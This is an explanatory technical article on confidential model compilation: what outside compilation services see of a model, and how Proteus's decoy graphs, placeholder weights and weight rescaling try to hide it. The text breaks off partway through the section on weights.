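# Confidential model compilation: having a secret AI model optimized by an outside service, and showing others what was deployed

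## What a model compilation service does and what it gets to see

Model compilation is the step between training a neural network and running it in a product. A trained model is a general description of calculations that almost any computer can carry out, but slowly. A compiler translates that description into instructions for a particular chip, so that the model runs faster and uses less memory and power. Companies that train models often leave this work to an outside service, which normally receives the entire model in readable form.

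The owner holds a secret model, and the compilation service turns it into fast code optimized for a given chip. Confidential model compilation covers the ways to get that code without revealing the model. Once the model is in use, a customer or regulator may want to know how accurate it is, or whether it is still the model the owner tested. The owner may be willing to answer without showing them the model.

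### Graph and weights

A neural network consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is the set of operations the network performs and how they connect. The weights are the numbers it learned in training. Engineers write the architecture down as a computational graph, which *PROTEUS*, by Gao, Haghifam and colleagues, defines as a directed acyclic graph. Its nodes are operations, its edges are the arrays of numbers that pass between them, and no path returns to the node where it began.

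As an example, a toy model sorts colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes using five operations in sequence. A convolution slides 16 small filters over the picture and produces 16 filtered copies, called channels. A normalization shifts and rescales each channel. An activation replaces every negative number with zero. Pooling averages each channel to one number, and a final layer turns the 16 averages into ten scores.

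That description, with the sizes of the arrays, is the whole architecture. The weights are 682 numbers: 448 in the convolution, 64 in the normalization and 170 in the final layer. Commercial models have millions to hundreds of billions of weights.

ONNX, a common format for passing models between tools, allows a model's graph to be stored in one file and its weights in another.

### From trained model to chip code

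The compiler first imports the model. It reads the graph, translates each operation into its own format and works out the size of every array. Import fails if the compiler does not support an operation, and someone then has to add it by hand. This makes secrecy harder, since an unusual operation may be what the owner wants to hide.

The compiler then changes the graph using what Gao and colleagues describe as rule-based transformations, some written by engineers and some generated automatically. One of the most useful is operator fusion, which merges neighbouring operations into one. In the toy model, the convolution writes 16,384 numbers to memory. The normalization reads them all and writes them back, and then the activation does the same, which makes five passes over the array. A fused operation does all three calculations on each number while it is still in the processor and writes the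 result once.

Constant folding is the other standard change. The compiler calculates in advance whatever depends only on numbers that are already fixed. The textbook case is a normalization that follows a layer with weights. During training the normalization adapts to the data, but afterwards its mean μ, deviation σ, scale γ and shift β are constants. A layer that computes y = wx + b, followed by a normalization that computes z = γ(y − μ)/σ + β, is therefore the same as a single layer with

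w′ = γw/σ and b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β.

Suppose w = 2 and b = 1, and the normalization has mean 3, deviation 2, scale 4 and shift 0.5. Then w′ = 4 · 2/2 = 4, and b′ = 4 · (1 − 3)/2 + 0.5 = −3.5. For the input 5, the original layer gives 11, and the normalization turns this into 4 · (11 − 3)/2 + 0.5 = 16.5. The folded layer gives 4 · 5 − 3.5 = 16.5. The two results agree for every input, apart from rounding on a real chip. In the toy model, the same calculation happens once per channel, and the normalization's 64 numbers are no longer needed.

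Anyone with the graph can see that a normalization follows a layer and could be folded into it, but calculating the 4 and the −3.5 requires the weights. A service without the weights could still point out the possible fold and leave the arithmetic to the owner.

The compiler then generates code for the chip. For each remaining operation, it chooses how to split the arrays into blocks that fit in the fast memory, what order to process them in, and which part of the chip to use. A phone may have a neural processing unit, a graphics processor and an ordinary processor. The neural unit is usually the fastest but supports the fewest operations. The compiler's choices depend on the kinds of operation and the sizes of the arrays, and rarely on the values in the arrays.

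Because nobody can reliably predict which version will be fastest, compilers and engineers try several on the real chip and time them. Qualcomm's *How it works* describes how the chip maker's own compilation service times a model. The service generates random input, runs the model on it many times in a tight loop and reports the shortest time, because background activity on the device only adds delay. It doesn't use the owner's real data for this. Random weights of the right sizes would mostly work too, since a chip usually takes as long to multiply by 0.3 as by 0.7.

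Two further steps change the model's numbers. One is quantization, which replaces precise numbers with coarser ones, typically 32-bit values with 8-bit integers. If a layer's weights lie between −1.27 and 1.27, the compiler can use increments of 0.01, so that 0.634 becomes the integer 63. The compiler needs the range of the weights to choose the increment. It also needs the range of the arrays inside the running model, which it measures using sample inputs.

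The chip maker STMicroelectronics (ST) explains in the documentation for its own compilation service that a customer who uploads no data gets a model quantized on random numbers, which is good enough to measure memory and speed but useless for judging accuracy. To get an accurate model, the customer has to supply representative data, which for a classifier means examples balanced over all the classes. Quantization can thus expose a sample of the owner's data as well as the architecture and the weights. Pruning, the other step of this kind, removes weights that contribute little, so whoever does it has to look at the weights.

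| Step | What it has to read | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Import | Graph and array shapes | Translates operations and works out sizes |
| Operator fusion | Graph and array shapes | The rules concern which operations are neighbours |
| Memory planning and chip code | Graph and array shapes | Sizes decide what fits where |
| Timed trials | Graph and array shapes | Random numbers can stand in for weights and inputs |
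| Folding a normalization into a layer | Graph and weights | The new weights are calculated from the old |
| Quantization | Graph, weights and usually sample inputs | The step size depends on the range of the values |
| Pruning | Graph and weights, often sample inputs | Small or useless weights have to be found |
| Accuracy check | The finished model and sample inputs | Outputs depend on every value |

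Most of the speed optimizations are in the upper half of the table, so an owner could in principle withhold the weights and still get much of the benefit. In practice, some optimizations depend on particular values. A compiler has to know that a constant is one before it can delete a multiplication by it, and code for a pruned model may depend on where the zeros are.

Some commercial tools also combine quantization with compilation. *NXP Ushers Agentic AI to the Edge with New AI Development Tools* (Hertz, 2026) describes an optimizer from the chip maker NXP that performs quantization, fusion, pruning and mapping to the chip in one coordinated flow. NXP combines these steps because, when engineers do them separately, one step can undo what an earlier one achieved. Such a tool needs the inputs for every step at once. Qualcomm instead made quantization a separate job, and its *Release Notes*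 (2026) record that it withdrew a combined compile-and-quantize command in February 2026.

### Why owners go outside

An owner who compiled a model in-house would have no confidentiality problem, and good compilers are free to download. One of them, TVM, can speed up a model by as much as 3.8 times. But Gao and colleagues argue that automatic tools still need specialists. Someone has to choose the range of versions the compiler will try, set the numerical precision and write support for new operations, and good network designers often lack these skills.

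Closed toolchains are a second obstacle. Chip makers do not expose every feature of their hardware, and parts of the software for Google's and Nvidia's chips are closed source. When the supplied tools perform badly, only the vendor can help.

The compiler may also be a trade secret. OctoML, a company that sold optimization as a service, applied proprietary techniques by hand for its customers, and a firm like that will not send its compiler to the model's owner for fear of piracy. The simplest way to protect either side's secret therefore exposes the other's. *PROTEUS*, which describes a system for hiding an architecture among decoys, has six authors, three of whom listed an affiliation with CentML, another company in this business. Those three knew the business from the inside, and they also had a stake in the view that owners need outside help.

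The third reason has become weaker. In October 2026 the compiler company Modular published the source code of its graph compiler, its runtime and the parts that target particular chips (*MAX is now source available and open to everyone*). The licence allows commercial use without fees. An owner whose processors are supported can compile in-house and read the compiler's code. Specialists are still scarce, however, and other vendors' hardware is still secret.

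Convenience probably matters as much as any of this. A developer who wants an app to run well on many phones would otherwise have to buy the phones. NXP's head of AI strategy, Ali Ors, told Hertz that new customers struggled even to install the tools, and that the company's cloud service was meant to get them started quickly.

### Qualcomm AI Hub Workbench and similar services

Qualcomm, whose processors run many Android phones, offers a service called AI Hub Workbench, which it describes as a set of hosted compiler tools. Users must upload a trained model, including both its graph and its weights. If an ONNX model's weights are stored in a separate file, they must upload that file too.

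The owner uploads the model, names a target device and submits a compile job. A profile job then runs the compiled model on a real phone or board, 100 times by default, and returns the time for each layer, the memory used and a diagram of the network. For an inference job, the owner uploads input data and gets back the model's outputs to check that they are still correct. Finally, the owner downloads the compiled file and builds it into an app. Qualcomm's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the service is free and has thousands of devices.

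In the same document, Qualcomm promises that all work on the platform is "private and secure" unless the user shares it. Other users cannot see a customer's models, and Qualcomm wipes customers' files from phones and other temporary storage when a job ends. The compiler needs a readable model, so Qualcomm's machines have to hold one. The privacy promise is a policy, and Qualcomm describes no technical barrier that would keep its own administrators from looking at the model.

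Qualcomm's promise to wipe temporary storage does not cover the copy of each uploaded model that it keeps in the customer's account. Since August 2024 the service has also saved intermediate stages of each compilation there, so one upload can leave several readable versions of the same model.

Qualcomm tells Workbench users that a model they own remains theirs to distribute. But Qualcomm's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover its websites in general, give the company a perpetual, irrevocable and transferable licence to use whatever users upload, for any purpose. It is unclear whether this licence covers models uploaded to Workbench. The terms apply to sites that link to them, but they do not name Workbench among the services they list, and the licence clause appears under the heading "Publishing Content", which suggests it was written for material such as forum posts. An owner with a valuable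 model would want written clarification from Qualcomm before uploading it.

By contrast, the *Developer Plan Terms of Service* of Edge Impulse, a platform on which customers build models, expressly count a customer's model architectures as customer data.

ST's Edge AI Developer Cloud works in much the same way. The customer uploads a model, and the service quantizes and optimizes it, times the result on boards at ST's premises and generates code. ST is more specific about storage than Qualcomm. Uploaded models sit in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the customer, ST's own software and the test boards can reach them. ST deletes a model after six months without activity, which is a long time to keep a readable copy of a secret, and an owner who wants it gone sooner has to remember to delete it. ST keeps sample data only as long as the task takes.

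NXP introduced its eIQ AI Hub in January 2026. The *eIQ AI Hub* guide describes a familiar process in which the customer uploads a model and a data set, optimizes the model, then measures it in simulation and on real hardware. Unlike similar services, it lets customers who are not allowed to use the cloud move the tools to their own premises. For a model that runs on NXP's chips, that option removes most of the confidentiality problem without any cryptography.

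### The independent optimizers

All three services belong to companies that sell the chips. A few years ago a model's owner could choose an independent firm instead, but Nvidia bought three of the better-known ones in little more than a year. One was Deci, an Israeli company that shrank models to need less computing power. Nvidia acquired it in May 2024 and dissolved it as a separate company.

Later in 2024, Nvidia acquired OctoAI, formerly OctoML, whose founders had helped create TVM. According to GeekWire, the price could exceed $250 million with incentives for staff, and OctoAI told customers that its commercial services would wind down from 31 October. Nvidia acquired CentML in June 2025, and CentML's customers received notice that operations would end on 17 July, as reported in BetaKit's *Nvidia acquires Canadian AI efficiency startup CentML* (2025).

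Other chip makers have done the same. Qualcomm completed its purchase of Modular in July 2026, in a deal worth $3.92 billion (Reuters, *Qualcomm to buy startup Modular for $4 billion in AI software push*, 2026). AMD bought MK1, which specializes in running models at high speed, and later FastFlowLM (Outlook Business, *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities*). In June 2026, the South Korean chip designer Rebellions said it was acquiring the optimization company SqueezeBits (Wang, *AI chip startup Rebellions' acquisition of SqueezeBits signals push beyond hardware*, 2026).

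This means the owner may be giving its model to a chip maker. A chip maker has good reason to make customers' models run well, and its engineers know the hardware better than any outsider. But it also serves the owner's competitors and could use a clever design itself. Globes' *Israeli startup Deci.ai accelerates Nvidia's growth* describes how Deci's people went on to help Nvidia cut the size of language models. An owner who distrusts the chip maker has fewer services to choose from, and a large firm may end up responsible for keeping a small firm's promise of confidentiality. None of this is evidence that a chip maker has misused a customer's model.

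### Who could learn what

A model's architecture and its weights may each be worth stealing without the other, because both can take a lot of resources to produce. Gao and colleagues give an example of each. The search that produced the architecture of NASNet, an image-recognition network, took thousands of days of processor time, and a single training run to produce the weights of the language model GPT-3 cost $4.6 million. Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker who can only query the model, because it makes the weights easier to infer and misleading inputs easier to construct.

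The service is in the best position to learn all this. It normally holds the architecture, the weights and any sample data, as well as the timings and logs its tools produce. Gao and colleagues include the case where the optimizing party is the attacker.

The service's staff are a separate risk, because an employee may not honor the company's commitments even if the company does. Ordinary support requests bring staff into contact with models. For example, a Workbench user who shares a failed job with Qualcomm also shares the model.

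The service may run on a cloud host's machines, as ST's does on Microsoft's. The readable model then sits on those machines, and its owner may have no contract with the host.

An attacker could try to copy the model while it is being sent to the service. ST requires ordinary web encryption for every connection, which removes most of this risk. A thief with the owner's login could get the model without intercepting it.

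The last party is whoever holds the compiled file. If the model ships inside a phone app, that can be anyone who installs the app, including competitors. The file has to contain enough to run the model, and researchers have recovered a good deal of the original from such files. An owner who publishes the compiled file therefore gains less from perfect secrecy towards the compilation service than one who keeps the file on its own servers.

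An auditor stands in a different relation to the model from all of these. The auditor is a party other than the owner that checks some property of the model, for itself, for a customer or for a regulator, and the owner may want it to succeed. Three tools let an auditor learn something without receiving the model:

- A commitment is a short published value, such as a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint), that fixes the secret model without revealing it, so that the owner cannot later swap in another model unnoticed.
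- An attestation is a statement signed by the hardware that says which code is running in an enclave, an area of memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.
- A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, for instance that the committed model gets at least 90% of a public test right, which reveals nothing else.

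## Hiding the architecture among decoy graphs

An owner can hide an architecture from the compilation service by cutting the computational graph into pieces and mixing them with artificial decoys. The service optimizes every piece, and the owner then joins the real ones and discards the decoys. Proteus, a system that Gao and colleagues presented at the MLSys conference in 2024, uses this method. They describe it as the first work on keeping an architecture confidential while someone else optimizes it.

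Two established privacy techniques do not fit this problem. Differential privacy protects data by adding random noise, but noise in a computational graph would change what the model calculates. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, so it could protect the weights, but it leaves the operations and their connections visible. Proteus leaves the graph readable and tries to make it hard to find among decoys. It hides only the architecture, so the weights need separate protection.

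Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker, whether the service or an outsider, has every piece and knows exactly how Proteus works. Secrecy must therefore come from the random choices the owner's computer makes.

### How Proteus works

The simplest version of the idea would send the whole graph along with k complete decoys. The service would then hold the entire real graph, and an attacker would have only k + 1 graphs to check. Doubling the number of decoys would roughly double the attacker's work, but also the service's.

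Cutting the graph into pieces first makes the decoys much more effective, because the attacker has to find the real piece in every group. With ten real pieces and 20 decoys for each, the service optimizes 210 small graphs, while the attacker faces 21¹⁰ combinations. The cuts have a limited effect on optimization because most of a compiler's changes to a graph involve only an operation and its neighbours.

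Proteus makes the cuts with a method based on the Karger-Stein algorithm, which is used to split a graph in two by cutting the fewest edges. Proteus picks an edge at random and merges the two nodes at its ends. It repeats this until n nodes remain, each representing one piece of the original graph. The toy model described earlier has a convolution, a normalization, an activation, pooling and a final layer in a row. Suppose Proteus merges the convolution with the normalization, then the pooling with the final layer, then the activation with the first pair. That leaves two pieces, one with three operations and one with two.

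Random merging can produce pieces of very uneven size. A large piece reveals a lot about the model, and a small one leaves the compiler little to optimize. Proteus therefore runs the procedure several times and keeps the result with the most even sizes. It cannot place the cuts where they would interfere least with optimization, because the optimizations the service will apply are not known in advance.

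For each real piece, Proteus then makes k decoys. It starts with their shapes, meaning the nodes and connections without operations filled in. GraphRNN, a neural network that learns from existing graphs to generate similar ones, supplies a large pool of shapes. The edges in these graphs have no direction, but data flows through a model one way, so Proteus has to add directions. It finds the two nodes farthest apart and explores the graph outwards from one of them. It points every edge from the node it reached earlier to the one it reached later, so no path can lead back to its start.

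Proteus selects shapes that resemble the real piece in four respects:

- the number of nodes
- the average number of connections per node
- the diameter, which is the distance between the two nodes farthest apart
- the clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are also connected to each other

Even decoys that resemble the real piece could reveal it if they lay evenly on both sides of it, because an attacker could pick the one in the middle. Proteus therefore draws the decoys from a range of fixed width that contains the real piece but is shifted by a random amount. If the real piece has 10 nodes and the range is six wide, the decoys might have 5 to 11 nodes in one case and 9 to 15 in another.

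GraphRNN also produces some kinds of shape more often than others, which could make an unusual real piece stand out. Proteus corrects for this with importance sampling, weighting each shape by 1/p, where p is how common such shapes are in the pool. A shape three times as common therefore gets a third of the weight. Every value in the range is then equally likely, so the real piece's position in the range doesn't help identify it.

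Proteus then assigns an operation to each node. For example, an addition needs two arrays of compatible sizes, so it cannot go on a node with only one incoming edge. Proteus passes rules like this to Z3, a program that searches for solutions to a set of logical constraints. For convolutions and pooling, the solution must also include the filter size and the number of channels.

Many valid solutions would still look odd to an engineer. Proteus calculates how likely each solution's sequences of operations are in real models, where an activation commonly follows a convolution. It then excludes that solution from the search, runs Z3 again to find another, and finally keeps only the most likely of the solutions it found.

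Proteus creates another kind of decoy for models that resemble a popular network. It adds or removes nodes in the graphs of well-known models and fills in new operations around the changes. Without these decoys, the real pieces of a model based on ResNet, a widely used image-recognition network, might be the only ones that looked like ResNet.

The service receives n(k + 1) pieces, optimizes each one separately and returns them all. The owner picks out the n real pieces and joins them using a record of where the cuts were. If every optimized piece still does the same calculation as before, so does the whole model, apart from rounding. Proteus relies on the service to preserve each piece's calculation and does not check that it has.

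### What the owner and the service pay

The model loses some speed because the compiler cannot optimize across a cut. If a convolution and the addition after it end up in different pieces, the compiler cannot fuse them. Gao and colleagues measured the loss by comparing models optimized through Proteus with the same models optimized whole. They ran common image and language models 500 times each on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

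With the optimizer ONNXRuntime, the protected models ran 8% slower on average and 12% slower at worst. With the research compiler Hidet, the average slowdown was 2% and the worst was 4%, and one model ran 1% faster. Larger pieces reduce the slowdown, but they reveal more and leave fewer groups for the attacker to solve. The chosen size of 8 to 16 operations per piece kept the average slowdown below 10%.

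They also tried two models chosen to represent different kinds of owner. One of them, SEResNet, is a ResNet variant with small added blocks that rescale the channels. Optimizing it whole made it 1.66 times as fast, compared with 1.49 times through Proteus, a loss of about 10%.

The other model was an unusual architecture from NATS-Bench, a collection that researchers use to study automated network design. ONNXRuntime made this model 2.15 times slower without Proteus and 2.16 times slower with it, so Proteus barely changed the optimizer's effect, but there was no speedup to preserve. Owners of unusual architectures have the most to hide, and based on this test, the only one of such a case, they have no reason to expect outside optimization to help.

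The service has to do k + 1 times as much compiling, or 21 times as much with 20 decoys per piece. This is practical for the small models in the tests. According to Gao and colleagues, Hidet took 6 seconds on average to optimize a whole model, and 22 at most. With 50 decoys per piece, they put the time at 5 minutes on average and up to 18. But compilers that time many versions on a real chip can take much longer. At 21 times the work, a ten-hour tuning run would take almost nine days.

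Manual optimization is a bigger problem. Gao and colleagues accept that Proteus would be ineffective if engineers had to optimize each piece by hand, though they also call doing so "not infeasible" with 20 decoys. They argue that most manual effort goes into developing and tuning the compiler. But one of their reasons for using an outside service was that OctoML's specialists optimized customers' models by hand.

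### Counting the possible models

Gao and colleagues measure secrecy by the number of candidates, meaning the different models an attacker could assemble by taking one piece from each group. Before any attack, there are

(k + 1)ⁿ

candidates. For ResNet, with n = 10 and k = 20, this is 21¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10¹³. The formula assumes that the attacker knows which 21 pieces belong to the same group, and it ignores the different ways of joining the chosen pieces. Both assumptions make the attacker's task look easier than it may be.

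The evaluation measured how many candidates would survive an attack by a classifier trained to recognize decoys. The classifier is a graph neural network, which combines the information at each node with that of its neighbours and then averages over the whole graph. It gives each piece a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the piece is a decoy. Each test protected one model and trained the classifier on the others, so the training data excluded the model under attack.

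The attacker discards every piece whose score reaches a threshold. Discarding even one real piece would make it impossible to rebuild the exact model, so the threshold has to be above the score of the most suspicious real piece. In practice, an attacker would not know that score, but Gao and colleagues gave theirs the best possible threshold to get a cautious estimate.

If the classifier discards a share β of the decoys, each group still contains (1 − β)k decoys and the real piece. The number of candidates falls to

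[1 + (1 − β)k]ⁿ.

For ResNet, β was 0.451. Each group shrinks from 21 pieces to 1 + 0.549 · 20 = 11.98, which leaves 11.98¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁰, candidates. For BERT, a language model from 2018, n was 16 and β was 0.910. Each group shrinks to 1 + 0.09 · 20 = 2.8 pieces, which leaves 2.8¹⁶, or about 14 million, candidates. A computer could list that many in seconds, although the attacker would still need a way to recognize the right one.

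The table gives results for all nine models, with 20 decoys per piece. The last column is from a comparison using decoys with realistic shapes but random operations.

| Model | Pieces | Decoys discarded | Candidates before attack | Candidates after attack | After attack, with random operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MnasNet | 11 | 12% | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 9.6 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| MobileNet | 11 | 14% | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 7.7 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ |
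| Inception | 19 | 23% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 7,700 |
| DenseNet | 19 | 34% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 35% | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.3 × 10¹² | 7 |
| ResNet | 10 | 45% | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 6.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| RoBERTa | 16 | 86% | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 20 |
| XLM | 25 | 91% | 1.1 × 10³³ | 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| BERT | 16 | 91% | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 3 |

The paper's introduction gives 10³² as the upper end of the range after the attack, but the largest number in its results table for Proteus's own decoys is 1.2 × 10²³, for Inception.

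The last three rows are language models, and the classifier discarded about nine in ten of their decoys. Gao and colleagues do not explain why, but one likely reason is that the three architectures are so similar. RoBERTa is essentially BERT with a different training procedure, so a classifier attacking BERT had already trained on almost the same graph. The decoys may also imitate image models better, since the paper's comparison of graph statistics uses only real pieces from image models. If the first explanation is right, most owners of language models today would have the same problem, because their models are usually variations on the transformer and an attacker would have many similar models to train on.

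Having more pieces can raise the number of candidates enough to make up for weak decoys. XLM's groups shrink to 2.9 pieces, hardly better than BERT's, but it has 25 groups instead of 16 and therefore about 20,000 times as many candidates. The number of pieces also explains why Gao and colleagues report 1.2 × 10⁸⁷ candidates for SEResNet. The classifier discarded 44% of its decoys, about the same share as for ResNet, but SEResNet had 83 pieces. With ten, it would have had roughly as many candidates as ResNet.

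The NATS-Bench model, with 24 pieces and 50 decoys for each, was left with 1.2 × 10²¹ candidates. Both calculations leave out the real piece in each group. Including it would raise SEResNet's count about a thousandfold, so the exact figures matter little.

Gao and colleagues showed 13 machine-learning researchers from their own institution ten real pieces and ten decoys, and the average participant classified 52% correctly, about what guessing would achieve. This is reasonable evidence that the decoys look plausible at a glance, but weak evidence that they would fool an attacker with software, more time and all 210 pieces to compare.

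### Why a large count does not prove secrecy

The table's last column shows the limits of counting candidates. ResNet has 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates before the attack whether its decoys are good or bad, but when the decoys had random operations, the classifier eliminated all of them and left only the real model. The count before an attack depends only on the number of pieces and decoys, while the count after it applies only to the attack tried, and a stronger attack could leave fewer candidates.

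DenseNet's result is odd in the opposite way, because random operations appear to protect it better than realistic ones. In the test with random operations, the classifier gave at least one real piece a probability of almost 1 of being a decoy. Keeping that piece required a threshold of 1.000, at which the classifier could not discard any decoys. The classifier may still have been useful, since misjudging one piece out of 19 was enough to produce this result.

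An attacker need not follow the rules that the count assumes. It could rank the candidates, settle for a partly correct model, or use the fact that neighbouring pieces must fit together. Gao and colleagues tested none of these attacks in the paper or its appendix. Their graph statistics, classifier and survey all deal with pieces in isolation.

Ranking matters because the candidates are not equally likely. Research on anonymous communication had the same problem with the anonymity set, the group of users among whom an attacker cannot identify the sender or recipient of a message. *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity* (2002) pointed out problems with this measure and proposed entropy, which is based on each user's probability of having sent or received the message. Entropy can also be misleading. In an example from the survey *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015), 20 equally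 likely users have the same entropy as 101 users of whom one has a probability of one half, but an attacker's best guess is right 5% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

The Proteus classifier gives every piece a score, so an attacker could choose the least suspicious piece in each group. Suppose this choice were right 80% of the time, independently for each group. The attacker would get all ten pieces of ResNet right with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even if 61 billion candidates remained by the official count. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the real piece is the least suspicious, only how many decoys fall below the threshold.

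The same hypothetical attacker would find eight of the ten pieces on average. The count treats a model with one wrong piece as a complete failure, but a competitor may want only the part that is new. SEResNet's main innovation is a block of a few operations, small enough to fit in one piece. One of the real pieces that Gao and colleagues print has seven operations, including the sigmoid and multiplication typical of that block. A decoy printed next to it contains similar operations, so the service could not tell from the pattern alone that the block is real, but its engineers could still get an idea to try from it.

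An operation that the owner invented would be harder to disguise. If only the real pieces contain it, the service can use it to identify them. If Proteus puts it in the decoys too, the service sees it many times and learns that someone has invented it. The example pieces in the appendix contain only common operations.

The third attack uses array shapes. The array that one real piece outputs must be the size that the next real piece takes as input. Gao and colleagues describe constraints that make each decoy internally consistent, but they mention no rule that makes it fit the pieces in neighbouring groups. If ResNet's ten pieces formed a line and only one combination in ten fit at each of the nine joints, the 61 billion candidates would fall to about 60. An owner could prevent this by giving every decoy the same input and output sizes as the real piece in its group, but the service would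 then know the size of the array at every cut.

*Cache Telepathy* (2018) describes an attack that uses information about sizes to narrow down a large number of possible architectures. The attacking program shares a processor's cache, a small fast memory, with a running neural network. From traces in the cache, it infers how many matrix multiplications the network performs and how large the matrices are. For VGG, an image-recognition network, this reduced more than 10³⁵ possible architectures to 16. Unlike an attacker facing Proteus, the program had no decoys to eliminate, but it had to infer the sizes indirectly, whereas a compilation service receives them with the graph.

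### Lessons from quantum circuits

The closest parallel is in quantum computing, where users also send valuable designs to outside compilers. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. *TetrisLock* (2025) proposes splitting a circuit into two interlocking segments so that no single compiler sees all of it. Claims of secrecy in this line of work also rest on the number of possible arrangements. If m qubits cross the cut, the halves can be reconnected in m! ways, or about 1.3 trillion for 15 qubits.

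*Security Evaluation of Quantum Circuit Split Compilation under an Oracle-Guided Attack* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) describes an attack that can reduce the number of arrangements to consider for circuits split in two. The attacker has both halves and can run the finished circuit on inputs of its choice. Because quantum operations are reversible, the attacker can work out which inputs change only a few chosen qubits at the cut, then check whether only the expected part of the output changes. It can therefore solve one small group of qubits at a time. By the paper's formula, if 15 qubits form five separate groups of three, the attacker has 5 · 3! = 30 arrangements to consider instead of 1.3 trillion.

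In simulations on circuits with 4 to 15 qubits, the attack needed very few queries, and their number grew mostly in proportion to the depth of the circuit's second half. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the order of the qubits in the first half.

Neural networks are generally not reversible, so this attack does not transfer directly to Proteus. But the search shrinks in the same way whenever an attacker can check one part at a time. The classifier's attack leaves ResNet with ten groups of about 12 pieces, which make 61 billion combinations but only 120 pieces to check individually. A service that could also query the finished model, perhaps through a public app, might find a way to do this. Gao and colleagues did not test an attacker with that access.

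A second weakness is that compilation can remove much of a disguise. *Evaluating Quantum Circuit Protection Methods After Compilation* (Muyleang, Hour and Han, 2026) scored several methods by how much the protected circuit's structure differs from the original's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). One combination of techniques, Q-MaskCut, scored 0.88 on the compiled circuit, but only 0.42 after the provider compiled it again.

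They also discuss an earlier method, closely resembling Proteus, in which the user cuts a circuit into fragments, adds dummy ones and keeps the connections secret. Information attached to the fragments can still reveal what family of algorithm the circuit belongs to. Muyleang and colleagues caution that scores like theirs measure how different a circuit looks, not what a determined provider could infer.

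Proteus has not had a comparable test. The service sees each piece before and after optimization and can measure how much faster it becomes. Engineers design real networks to work well, while the decoys made with GraphRNN and Z3 only imitate their structure, so real and decoy pieces might respond differently to optimization. Training the classifier on the optimized pieces would show whether they do.

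As of December 2026, there appears to be no published attack on Proteus, no direct successor to it and no report of a company using it. Most recent work on model obfuscation instead aims to protect models already installed on users' devices. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026), for example, renames a model's operations with random strings that only a specially built library can recognize, so an outside compiler could not optimize those operations.

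The Proteus code is public under a permissive licence, and Gao and colleagues estimate that their experiments take less than ten hours to run. An outside team could therefore test the ranking and shape-fitting attacks with little effort.

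## Hiding the weights by omission, scrambling or encryption

Proteus hides a model's architecture but not its weights. To hide those, an owner can leave them out of the upload, scramble them or encrypt them. Without the weights, the service can do only the part of the compiler's work that depends on the graph alone. With scrambled weights it can do somewhat more, and with encrypted weights it could in principle do nearly everything, but with very high overhead.

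### Sending placeholder weights

The owner replaces every weight with a random number, keeps the arrays the same size and uploads the result. The service fuses operations, plans the memory, times different versions on the chip and returns a compiled file. The owner then replaces the random numbers with the real weights on its own machine.

Some compilers already support that last step. Nvidia's *Refitting an Engine* explains that TensorRT, the company's compiler for its graphics processors, can "refit" a compiled file with new weights if the user enabled this option when compiling it. Developers mostly use the feature to update a model without compiling it again. PyTorch's *Weight Refit* says that refitting is typically 80–95% faster than a full rebuild because it skips the timed trials. It also lists a use close to this one, in which a cloud service distributes a compiled file without weights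 and users fill in their own. For a version of the language model Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, Nvidia reports that the compiled file is about 66 GB with the weights and 61 MB without them.

The model keeps most of its speed because the owner can fold each normalization into its layer before uploading. It may lose some speed with GELU, an activation function that uses a few fixed coefficients. If TensorRT has to keep those coefficients replaceable, it can no longer fuse GELU with the convolution before it. The coefficients aren't secret, so the owner can use a finer-grained setting to mark only the learned weights as replaceable.

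A few operations, including running sums, cannot be refitted because TensorRT stores their results as constants. The owner can leave those operations outside the compiled file and let PyTorch run them. PyTorch's other suggestion, rebuilding the file whenever the weights change, would mean handing over the real weights.

TensorRT can leave the weights out of the compiled file, but by default this does not hide them from whoever runs the compiler. The compiler reads the real weights, optimizes on the assumption that the same weights will be put back, and only then removes them. The resulting file is as fast as an ordinary one. Running this default mode on placeholder weights would not solve the problem, because an optimization that suits the placeholders could be wrong for the real weights.

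The owner has to quantize the model locally, because quantization requires the real weights. The owner can then upload random integers in place of the quantized weights. If the compiler also needs the true quantization increments, the service learns roughly how large the weights in each layer are.

Pruning is also the owner's job. If the owner removes whole channels, the service sees smaller arrays but not which channels are missing. Scattered zeros are harder to hide because code that skips them has to contain their positions, so the owner must either reveal the pattern or give up the speedup. A tool like NXP's, which quantizes, prunes and fuses in one flow, is therefore of little use with placeholder weights.

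### Reordering and rescaling the hidden units

An owner who wants the service to quantize the model has to send numbers that behave like the real weights. This is possible because many different sets of weights give a neural network exactly the same outputs.

For example, a small network might have one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the hidden values, each multiplied by its unit's outgoing weight. If the incoming weights are W1 = (1, −2) and the input is x = 2, the hidden units calculate 2 and −4, which become 2 and 0. With outgoing weights W2 = (3, 1), the output is 3 · 2 + 1 · 0 = 6.

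Now multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 2 and the second's by 5, divide their outgoing weights by the same factors, and swap the two units. This gives

W1′ = (−10, 2) and W2′ = (0.2, 1.5).

For x = 2, the units calculate −20 and 4, which become 0 and 4, and the output is again 0.2 · 0 + 1.5 · 4 = 6. The scaling leaves the output unchanged for every input, because multiplying by a positive factor gives the same result before or after negative values are set to zero.

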